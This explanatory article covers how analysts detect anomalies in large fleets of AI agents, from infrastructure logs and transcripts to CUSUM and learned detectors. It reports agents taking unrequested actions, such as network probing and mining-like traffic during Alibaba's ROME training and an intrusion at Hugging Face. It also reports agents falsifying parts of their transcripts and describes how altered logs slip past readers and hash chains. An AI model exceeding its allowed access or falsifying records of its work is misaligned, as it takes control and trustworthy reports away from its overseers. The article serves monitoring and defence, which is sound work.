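# Detecting unexplained anomalies in large networks of deployed AI systems: analyst methods and their limits

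## AI fleets and the records they leave

Anomaly detection in AI fleets is a branch of computer security in which analysts search the records of many running AI systems for events nobody planned. In a typical case, several thousand AI agents are working through coding tasks when a firewall flags a burst of network requests that no task required and no engineer ordered. The analyst has to find out which agents sent the requests and why.

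An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as those for running code or opening web pages. A fleet is all the running AI systems that one operator runs or one analyst can observe. Fleets can be very large. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one round of tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

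A team at the Chinese company Alibaba encountered something close to the night-time case while training a model named ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations early one morning, all from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security incident, either a badly configured network control or a break-in from outside. When the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, the team compared the time stamps of the firewall alerts with the records of the agent's runs. They found that the odd traffic, which no task prompt had asked for, consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code.

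The team had considered in turn the three explanations that analysts weigh for almost any such event. An attack is activity that a hostile person or group directs, including by hijacking an AI agent. A bug is a fault in software, configuration or data that causes the event without anyone intending it. Autonomous behaviour means actions an AI system chose that neither its operator nor an attacker asked for. The Alibaba evidence eventually pointed to this third explanation.

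A log is a computer system's time-stamped record of events. A transcript contains the instructions, output, tool calls and tool results from one agent's run. An anomaly is an event or pattern that would be improbable if the system were behaving normally. Anomalies are not necessarily dangerous. An agent that reads ten times its usual number of files may simply have a bigger job. An alert about it would then be a false positive, which is an alert raised when there is no real problem.

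Coordinated events are events in several systems that coincide more often than they would if the systems acted independently. The systems need not communicate. For example, a thousand agents may fetch the same file at two in the morning because one scheduler starts them all. Analysts use the term "common cause" for a shared input, schedule, fault or model version that makes systems act alike without communicating.

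### Three kinds of record

Infrastructure logs come from the machines and networks on which agents run. A firewall records the time, source and destination of connections it allows or blocks. An identity service records accounts' requests for access, and a DNS server, which turns site names into network addresses, records each name that a machine looks up. Operators get much of this without modifying the agent. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, points to security services that already analyse logs of API calls (requests from one program to another), network flow and DNS look-ups. The operator's security team, which usually reads these logs, can establish from them that a certain machine made a connection at a certain second under a certain credential, but not what task the agent was doing.

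To explain an anomaly, analysts need the agent's transcript. A full transcript contains the user's request, the documents the agent retrieved, every tool call with its result, and sometimes the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Few people outside the operator ever see one. Researchers from METR and Redwood obtained about 1,300 transcripts, but they had to work at OpenAI's offices for six days, and OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from their report. Most outside accounts of AI incidents draw on much less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. It recommends giving investigators activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

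Agents also leave traces on other people's systems. When an agent opens a web page, signs in to a service or uploads a file, the server records the action in a log that the agent's operator does not control. The affected organisation may therefore notice an event before the operator does. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an AI agent system four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Some traces are public, such as the edit history of a wiki or the results that a URL-scanning service publishes, and outside researchers can read them without asking anyone. However, the server's owner sees only an address, an account and a request, and often cannot tell whether a person or a program sent the request, let alone on whose instructions.

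### Following one action

An analyst has to join these records to reconstruct a whole event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how, using example records that Zhao constructed for teaching. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under firm policy, a person must approve every email to an outside address that has an attachment before the agent sends it. On 4 March 2026, one email leaves three entries on the firm's own systems.

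| Time | Who writes the entry | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The authorization server, which issues permissions | A named user approves permission g-5531 for one recipient and one attachment |
| 10:02:14 | The agent, in its own log | A call to the email tool, labelled tx-19, with permission g-5531, the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| 10:02:15 | The mail gateway, through which all outside email passes | Delivery to the same recipient, with a hash that the gateway computed |

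A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. The entries from the authorization server and the gateway are infrastructure logs, and the agent's log stands in for the transcript. The analyst uses time stamps to narrow the search to a few seconds, then matches entries by their identifiers. The permission number links the agent's entry to the approval, and the recipient and hash link it to the delivery. The gateway computed the hash from the attachment it delivered, so the match is stronger evidence than a copied label would be.

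Zhao's example covers only the firm's own records. The recipient's mail server would normally log the message's arrival too. That trace is on somebody else's system, so the firm can read it only if the recipient shares it.

Time stamps alone would not be enough to identify an event in a busy fleet. *13 million tool calls*, the software company Elastic's account of the coding agents its own developers use, reports over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in the first two months. That averages about two and a half events per second, so several events may well share the same time stamp. Elastic's log lines therefore also include the user, machine, model and session number.

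Shared identifiers can also link records across organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their separate investigations because the same credentials, hostname and outside account appeared in both companies' records.

### What breaks the join

If forty agents sign in to a service with one password, the service's log records all their work under one name, and an analyst can't tell from that name which agent did what. OpenAI's research environment had this weakness because many workloads used a single credential for the internal service that supplied their software packages. In a smaller case from Zhao, the mail gateway shows four outside emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.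 An analyst can't tell which happened without another record that shows which program connected to the gateway.

An agent that works under an employee's account causes similar confusion, which can put the employee under suspicion. Coding agents run commands on a developer's laptop, inside programs the developer started, and Elastic notes that security software on the laptop cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. The monitoring company Datadog found the same problem in a service's log. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, describe a log that shows an engineer's access token read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent running in the engineer's session made the request. They recommend recording three identities for every action: the person or service that began the work, the agent that asked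 for the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a similar project to make each action traceable to the agent's own identity and from there to the human authority that delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

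Clocks on different computers drift apart, and a difference of a few seconds can make logs show events in the wrong order. In Zhao's example, the user approves the email at 10:02:11 and the agent sends it at 10:02:14. If the authorization server's clock ran four seconds fast, it would record the approval at 10:02:15, and an email that complied with the policy would appear to have been sent before anybody approved it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that when agents run on systems with independent clocks, nobody can verify which event led to which without cryptographic proof. The order of events hours apart is seldom in doubt, but agents often hand work to one another within a second or two, and the warning applies fully to those handoffs.

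Some transcripts lack timestamps for individual actions. Those that METR received gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

Records are also lost when machines are short-lived. Many agents run in containers, temporary computing environments that the platform creates for one task and then discards. A network log records an address, but the platform may have assigned that address to another machine by the time an analyst looks it up. Discarding the container also erases its memory. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, in part because containers had reset during the run. Shutting an agent down loses its memory, open sessions and pending operations, so AWS's guidance for an agent that behaves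 oddly is to save a snapshot of these first, then revoke its credentials, then warn the systems that depend on it.

Sometimes an entry is missing. For one email in Zhao's example, the agent's log has no shared label and lists no permission, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains an approval. Zhao argues that the correct finding is that the question of a violation is undecidable, since an approval may have been given even though no record of it survives. The lost log is a separate finding.

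### What engineering teams found missing

A company can deploy agents without keeping the records that the examples so far assume. Elastic gave hundreds of developers an agent that could run commands and edit files on their laptops, then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Its security team wrote a script of about 280 lines that adds a line to a log whenever the agent uses a tool.

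Even then, the collection failed at first. The agent's software read its configuration only at startup, so no events arrived until the developers restarted the program, even though the company's deployment tool reported success on every machine. An analyst looking at the log from those first days would have seen no sign of a problem. The team had expected commands to be the most common event, but the finished log showed that agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands. The agents also connected to more than 300 outside tool servers, 86% of which were used by only one or two people each.

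At Datadog, Levine and colleagues found that an application's log could contain an agent's final API call but not the prompt, retrieved document or tool result behind it. The diagnosis often depends on this missing context, because the API call looks the same whether the cause is an attack, a fault or the agent's own choice. If a document the agent read contained a planted instruction, the event is an attack; otherwise, a fault or the agent's own choice is more likely. The team also found agents that bypassed the company's approved gateway and sent requests straight to an AI provider, so an inventory drawn from gateway traffic would have missed them. They advise operators to record the exact model version each agent uses. Without it, an analyst who sees fifty agents misbehave together cannot check whether a recent model update is the common cause.

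Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, sort gaps in agent logs by what they prevent an investigator from doing. In one case, a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an investigator cannot reconstruct what happened. In another, the log records that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an investigator cannot tell whether the two entries describe routine work or an evasion of the rules. Nian and colleagues report that retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents are among the steps that existing tools record worst. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log format lacks, nobody can decide from the log whether an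 agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

Hand-offs between agents matter most in a fleet. One agent may delegate a task to another, which calls an outside service, and if the log holds only the second agent's call, an analyst will investigate the wrong agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that directs the agents responsible for keeping log trails coherent across agents and organisations. It says logs should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Elastic's log, one of the better documented in real use, records tool calls but not prompts or reasoning.

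### Privacy and storage

Elastic designed its script to record the command, file path and tool name, but not file contents, prompts or the model's replies, so that it could tell its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. Before the rollout, it published an internal page on what it would collect and who could query it, and it closed the data to most of its security staff. Because the log shows only actions, an analyst could see what an agent did after following a planted instruction but would have to guess at the cause.

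The common technical standards also favor leaving prompts and replies unrecorded. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of the OpenTelemetry open standard for how programs report their activity, requires any software that captures prompts and replies to let the operator turn that capture off, and lists data privacy among the main reasons. The monitoring vendor OpenObserve explains that the standard excludes this text by default, unless an operator enables it, because it routinely contains personal data. A team that installs standard monitoring and changes nothing will therefore have token counts, model names and durations from the day of an incident, but not the prompts and replies it most wants to read.

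*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log is a valuable target for thieves, because it may contain the full task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data that the agent retrieved and details of its access tokens. Operators can reduce the danger by encrypting individual fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long they keep the data, but each of these measures also slows investigations or leaves them with less data.

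The other constraint is the volume of records. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levine and colleagues report that the number of tokens in an average request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer and quadrupled for customers at the 90th percentile. Standing instructions made up 69% of the input, and because they tend to stay the same between requests, an operator could save a lot of space by storing them once. It is harder to reduce the amount of reading. Many of the transcripts in the METR investigation ran to millions of tokens each. The investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and still regarded the agents' judgement as a weak point in their findings.

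Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given question about an agent, so an operator could comply with it and still be unable to explain a burst of odd requests.

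### How far to trust a transcript

A transcript is the fullest of the three records and also the easiest to doubt, because the software under investigation usually writes it. This software, called the harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and saves a record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the record's only writer in every one.

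Such a record can mislead even when no one intends it to. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a related reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model were missing tool calls the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete.

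Agents also sometimes falsify records deliberately. The METR and Redwood investigation of August 2026 found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and human readers to judge altered and untouched records separately. The best-performing model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%, which would produce too many false positives for an analyst to handle. The human readers, who decided by majority in groups of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Larger alterations were no easier to detect than small ones.

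Cryptographic seals can reveal changes made to a record after the harness writes it, but not whether the harness wrote the truth. In a hash chain, for example, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. When Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false entries in 28 runs, the chain passed verification in all of them.

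A second record kept outside the harness did work. The researchers logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, then compared this log with the harness's own record. The comparison exposed items the harness had left out, which appeared only in the outside log, and items it had made up, which appeared only in its own record. On runs for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 untouched records. The researchers made the alterations themselves and used only coding tasks, so the figures do not measure how well the method would work against an agent trying to defeat it. Even if the detection rate were considerably lower, it would still be better than the readers' results.

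Zhao gives the logical reason. Suppose an agent must get approval for every email it sends, and its log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same either way, so no method that reads only the log can establish that the agent followed the rule. A mail gateway that the agent cannot write to would have a record of any third email, which would distinguish the two cases.

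Records that an agent cannot write to are better evidence of what happened than records it can. They include firewall and identity logs that other teams keep, and the logs of outside organisations. The transcript remains the best source on why an agent acted, but an analyst should treat any action that appears only there as an unverified claim by the agent. The Alibaba team was right to start from the firewall's alerts and then use the agent's records to explain them.

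NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with, and overhead is a weak reason to go without them. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Making sure the logs cover every action is harder. A gateway's log can show that nothing improper left the organisation's systems only if every action has to pass through the gateway, and Datadog found agents bypassing its gateway.

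## Measuring how unusual one system's behaviour is

An anomaly score expresses how improbable a system's recorded behaviour would be if the system were working normally. To compute one, an analyst picks a quantity to measure in the logs, builds a baseline (a statistical description of normal behaviour), and calculates how improbable a new value is under that baseline. The analyst also sets a threshold at which the score triggers an alert.

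### Choosing a quantity and a baseline

Analysts usually get the quantity by counting. For example, an analyst can use the session numbers in Elastic's log to count the tool calls in each session. Other logs show how many network addresses a machine contacted for the first time, or how much data it sent out. The choice of quantity limits what an analyst can find. A count of tool calls can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, because it makes far more calls than usual, but may miss an agent that sends a customer database to a new address, since that may take only two calls.

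AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests tracking how many reasoning steps an agent takes, how often it picks each tool, how often it passes a case to a person and how many tasks it completes. According to the guidance, speed and error rates are not enough on their own because subtle changes tend to appear first in the agent's behaviour.

An agent's own past is a good comparison where there is enough of it, and AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. A container that exists for ten minutes can't provide that, so the analyst has to pool records from similar systems and decide which systems count as similar. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured how much Microsoft 365 applications differ. The median session of Deep Research, an agent that answers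 a request through a long series of searches, made 13 model calls, and the 99th percentile was 160. For enterprise chat, the figures were 3 and 52. A session with 100 model calls would therefore be very unusual in enterprise chat but much less unusual in Deep Research.

Sessions on a single platform differ too. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of traffic from a large production platform for general-purpose agents. People started 64% of the tasks, and automatic triggers started the rest. The 99th percentile was 39 model requests for tasks started by people but only 16 for automatic ones, so a task with 30 requests is unusual only if it started automatically. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, although automatic tasks kept a steadier pace. A baseline that ignores the hour will therefore miss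 a burst at 3 a.m. that would be normal at noon.

Comparing a system with similar ones misses a fault that changes the whole group, because no member stands out from the others. Analysts can detect such a change only by comparing the group with its own past or by running a test across systems.

### Tail probabilities and thresholds

The usual measure of improbability is the tail probability, the chance that normal behaviour would produce a value at least as high as the new one:

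p(x) = Pr(X ≥ x)

Here x is the new value, and X stands for the values that normal behaviour produces. With enough history, an analyst can estimate p by counting. If r of n past sessions reached x, p is about (r + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose an agent has 9,999 past sessions, and 4 of them made at least 60 tool calls. A new session with 60 calls then has an estimated tail probability of 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Adding one to both r and n keeps the estimate above zero, since an event that has not happened may still be possible.

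This caution applies to first contacts with a network address. If an agent has never contacted a certain address in 3,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or one session in a thousand, by a statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, such contacts would occur throughout the day in a busy fleet.

The threshold depends on how many chance alerts the team can tolerate. If normal sessions cross the threshold with probability p and the fleet runs N sessions a day, the team should expect N × p chance alerts a day. A team with a million daily sessions that can tolerate one chance alert a day needs p to be one in a million. The team cannot find that threshold from the 9,999 past sessions, because the smallest probability they can yield is one in ten thousand. Analysts therefore often assume that the counts follow a known mathematical distribution and extrapolate from it.

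The assumption can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose sessions average 5 tool calls, the fleet runs a million sessions a day, and any session with 20 or more calls sets off an alert.

| Assumed distribution | Mean | Variance | Probability of 20 or more calls | Chance alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5 | 5 | 0.00000035 | about 0.35 |
| Geometric | 5 | 30 | 0.026 | about 26,000 |

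A Poisson distribution would fit if every session lasted equally long and the agent called tools independently at a constant rate. A geometric distribution fits an agent that has a 5/6 chance of making another call at each step and otherwise stops. The probability of reaching 20 calls is then (5/6)^20, or about 0.026. Both distributions have the same average, so an analyst who knows only the average cannot choose between them. Under the geometric distribution, the analyst would have to raise the threshold from 20 calls to 82 to cut chance alerts to about one every three days.

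Real sessions can be even more uneven. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 12 model requests per session, but the median session had 2 and the 99th percentile was 250. A Poisson distribution with the same average would put the 99th percentile at 21, and a geometric one would put it below 60. Neither distribution is safe for setting an alert threshold in a fleet like this. An analyst does better to take the threshold from the recorded percentiles of a large sample, separately for each application, and to treat any extrapolation beyond them as a guess.

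### Spikes and slow drifts

A threshold on single values works well for a spike, such as an agent that suddenly makes 300 calls. Factories have long plotted measurements this way, on what engineers call Shewhart charts, and the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* credits these charts with detecting large shifts quickly. A slow drift can stay under such a threshold indefinitely. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, instead adds up small excesses over time:

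S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the value in period t, μ is the baseline mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. The sum S starts at zero, and the test raises an alert when S_t exceeds a limit h, which the statistical software maker JMP calls the decision interval. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero. Otherwise, a quiet month would produce a large negative sum that a later increase would have to cancel before the test could raise an alert.

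Suppose an agent normally averages 5 tool calls per session each day, and the analyst sets k at 0.5 and h at 4. A separate single-day alert goes off whenever the daily average exceeds 8. If the average rises to 6 and stays there, the single-day alert never goes off, but the cumulative sum grows by 6 − 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day, reaches 4.0 on the eighth day and sets off an alert on the ninth, at 4.5. If the average instead jumps to 9 for one day and then returns to 5, the single-day alert goes off that day, but the cumulative sum rises only to 3.5, below h, and then shrinks by 0.5 a day. A team therefore needs both tests to catch both small lasting increases and large brief ones.

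The cumulative sum is also good at catching sudden changes that last. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, notes that it can be more powerful than a Shewhart chart at detecting sudden shifts in a manufacturing process. A mirrored version of the formula adds up shortfalls, which suits an agent that is slowly producing fewer log entries, perhaps because the logging has partly failed.

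Engineers judge a chart by its average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before the chart signals a problem. This should be long on a healthy system. If the daily averages in the example follow a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 340 days for each agent. At that rate, 10,000 agents with a chart each would produce about 30 false alarms a day. Raising h to 5 would cut this to about 11 a day, but detection in the example above would take two days longer.

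JMP also describes a "head start", in which S begins above zero. This makes the chart respond faster to a problem that is present from the start, and has little effect when the process is healthy. It could be useful in the first days after a change to an agent, when faults are more likely.

### Scoring the order of events

Counts of an agent's tool calls don't record their order. An agent that reads a private file and then sends an email can have the same counts as one that does the reverse, but only the first could have emailed the file's contents.

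DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, was an early and influential method for scoring how unusual the order of events is. It sorts log lines into types by removing the parts that vary, such as addresses and file names. A neural network (an LSTM) trained on normal logs then predicts the type of the next line from the preceding ones. If the actual type is not among the few the network ranks most likely, DeepLog marks the line as an anomaly. A more general method scores each event by its surprise, −log Pr(next event | earlier events), and adds up these scores over a session.

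Methods of this kind scored very high on the standard test datasets, but later work showed that the tests had been too easy. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) retested five leading deep-learning detectors on four public datasets. They found that the choice of training data, the grouping of log lines and the share of anomalies all strongly affected the results, and concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

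Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*. They kept six detectors fixed and changed only how they divided the data between training and testing. They measured average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every anomalous window above every normal one. On the BGL dataset, which comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, random ranking scores about 0.10, the share of windows that contain an anomaly.

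| Detector on BGL | Random split | Trained on earlier logs, tested on later ones |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM reading the sequence of events | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Decision trees using event counts | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Decision trees using the words in each event | 0.992 | 0.676 |

A random split puts neighbouring stretches of log in both the training and test halves, so most of what appears in the test also appeared in training. An operator always trains a detector on earlier logs and scores later ones. In the time-ordered test, 1,222 of the 2,746 types of log line first appeared after the training period. The word-based detector performed best, probably because new messages often share words with old ones.

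The other dataset, HDFS, comes from a distributed file system. Its 575,061 sessions contain only 589 distinct combinations of event counts, so after a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions matched a combination in the training data. When Xiao and colleagues kept identical combinations on the same side of the split, the simplest detector, a linear model on event counts, scored highest at 0.867, while the LSTM averaged 0.627. These results are a reason to doubt any detector supported only by a score near 1 on a randomly split dataset.

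### Scoring content

For AI agents, the problem is often in the text of a tool call, while the number and order of calls stay the same. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors that saw only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a code derived from its inputs) with detectors that also saw the text of inputs and responses. The detectors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where random guessing gives 0.5. On tasks not seen in training, the metadata-only detectors reached 0.64 and those that also saw the text reached 0.89.

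When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the metadata score rose to 0.90 because the detector had learned which tools belong to which task. The content score is also in doubt because the dataset's harmless sessions came from eight AI models but its attacks targeted only one, so a detector may have partly learned to recognise that model.

A language model can read a session directly. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested many such detectors on BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird, another supercomputer dataset. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real problems) and recall (the share of real problems that raise an alert) on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompting a model without examples gave an average score of 57.6. Several models they had trained on labelled logs averaged about 99.

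Li and colleagues also trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones, but got more encouraging results than Xiao and colleagues. Their detectors were much larger models, but the two teams also sampled the data differently, and nobody has yet separated the effects of model size and sampling. High scores on one dataset did not always carry over to another. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, scored 98.3 on BGL, 62.6 on HDFS and 10.3 on Thunderbird, where it missed about 95% of the anomalies. A larger version of the same model scored 97.9 on Thunderbird, a difference that testing only on BGL would not have revealed.

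*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared language models with the statistical anomaly detector in OpenSearch, a widely used log-search program, on security logs. The test had 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. OpenSearch found 13 of the 51, fewer than the best language models. It raised no false alerts, but with only 24 normal scenarios, its true false-alert rate could still be as high as 12%.

Training a detector on labelled examples also helps with agents' transcripts. *OpenClawBench* (2026) fine-tuned a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, on 9,809 labelled agent runs to recognise problems such as ignored errors and conclusions drawn from weak evidence. The fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model working without examples, on runs from every agent in the test. The drawback is that an operator has to label the runs first.

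Some agent failures are hard to spot by reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that when an agent skips a required check, the run looks like ordinary text and tool use. It cites a study by Advani on detecting runs in which agents wrongly reported success. The study tested five language models as judges with five prompting strategies, and no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

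### Layered detectors

Having a large model read every session is slow and expensive, so some designs use simple statistics to choose which sessions it reads. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. The first uses small statistical and machine-learning models to screen all traffic for outliers. The second assesses the flagged sessions and explains its verdict in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls and their inputs. The service looks for misused tools, abused privileges, faults that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and runaway use of computing power. It works on copies of the logs, so it does not slow the agents down, but it cannot stop an action before it happens.

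The service can't find problems that its first layer misses. If that layer passes on 80% of the real problems and the later layers recognise 90% of those, the service finds 72%. A better model in the later layers could raise that to at most 80%. The service also works only for operators who record prompts and responses, which the OpenTelemetry standard leaves off by default. Google Cloud's overview explains how such a system works but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the system performs.

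*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) does report error rates for a similar design, which monitors applications made of several cooperating agents. LumiMAS logs when each agent starts and finishes, each call to a model and each use of a tool. It takes measurements such as running time and number of tokens from these logs, and converts the agents' text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It feeds both to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained only on ordinary runs reconstructs them well and strange ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score.

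The team built or adapted seven applications and simulated more than 2,000 ordinary runs of each. Each test set held 200 logs, half of which contained failures that the team had provoked or that the application was designed to produce. For comparison, the team had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judge the logs. The table gives the results for the applications built on CrewAI, one of two agent platforms in the study. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that set off an alert.

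| Failure | LumiMAS accuracy | LumiMAS false-positive rate | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.765 | 0.116 | 0.574 | 0.064 |
| Biased answers | 0.664 | 0.326 | 0.907 | 0.112 |
| Hostile instructions in the user's request | 0.802 | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.492 |
| Hostile instructions on a web page | 0.941 | 0.060 | 0.547 | 0.872 |
| False information in the agents' database | 0.477 | 0.654 | 0.797 | 0.296 |

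On average, LumiMAS had an accuracy of 0.750, a recall of 0.768 and a false-positive rate of 0.267. It took 0.057 seconds per decision, against 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge. The results for each type of anomaly are more informative than the averages. The web-page attack trapped agents in a long series of links, which greatly changed running times and call counts. LumiMAS detected it well, and LogBERT, an older detector that sees only the sequence of log events, did slightly better. Poisoned information in a database barely changes running times or call counts, and LumiMAS did worse than chance at detecting it. A version that used only the agents' text reached 0.715.

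More than a quarter of harmless runs set off an alert, far too many for a large fleet, where real problems are rare. A second stage, in which a language model classifies each flagged run and can dismiss it as harmless, cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. Solomon and colleagues chose each LumiMAS threshold by its F1 score on a separate set of 200 logs, half of which contained failures. Few operators have this advantage, and an operator who has not yet seen a failure must choose the threshold from normal runs alone.

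### Why AI agents are hard to baseline

Most of these methods assume that normal behaviour is stable for long enough to measure. Much conventional software does roughly the same thing every day, but an agent's behaviour changes with its task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the mix of tools varies substantially between kinds of work, with web tools prominent in some and running programs in others. The mix also depends on the model. File edits made up 51% of all tool calls with one version of Gemma, which set it apart from the other models tested. A baseline for tool use may therefore reflect the tasks or the model in use when it was measured more than the agent itself.

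New tools are a bigger problem because they can sharply increase false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on agent runs, then hid tool names during testing to simulate newly added tools. One simple detector wrongly flagged 19% of harmless runs when every tool was known and 66% when none was. For a detector that used the sequence of tools, the rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training had never set the value that these detectors used for an unknown tool, and that value happened to push their scores towards "attack". When the researchers also hid some tool names during training, the sequence detector's rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Solomon and colleagues also found that replacing a tool made retraining necessary, but rewording a task without changing its meaning usually did not.

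A model can change overnight without any change in the operator's own configuration, because providers alter its weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions and write code differently. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had gone off.

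An operator can look for such changes by sending the same saved requests to the system before and after an update. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for the comparison:

D = Pr(g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x))

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 60 of 2,000 saved requests produce a different type of outcome after an update, D is 0.03, and an analyst can read those 60 to see whether the change is for the better. D does not detect changes in the content of answers when the model still answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately. Because providers do not always announce their updates, the comparison is most useful when the operator runs it every day.

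A strict response to a model update is to discard the baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent, clearing the old data and building a new baseline before the agent resumes. It warns that comparing a new model with an old baseline produces either false alarms or a false sense of coverage. This approach is sound but slow. If the model changed every month, a baseline that takes two to four weeks to collect from live traffic would be incomplete for about half the time or more. Replaying saved tasks is faster, but it works only if those tasks still resemble the real ones.

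AWS recommends a rolling baseline that covers only recent data. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. However, a rolling baseline absorbs slow changes. If an agent sends out 2% more data each week, no week looks odd compared with the one before, yet after a year the volume has almost tripled. Keeping an old baseline as well, and running the cumulative-sum test against it, would expose the trend. An analyst would then have to judge whether the business had grown or the agent had changed.

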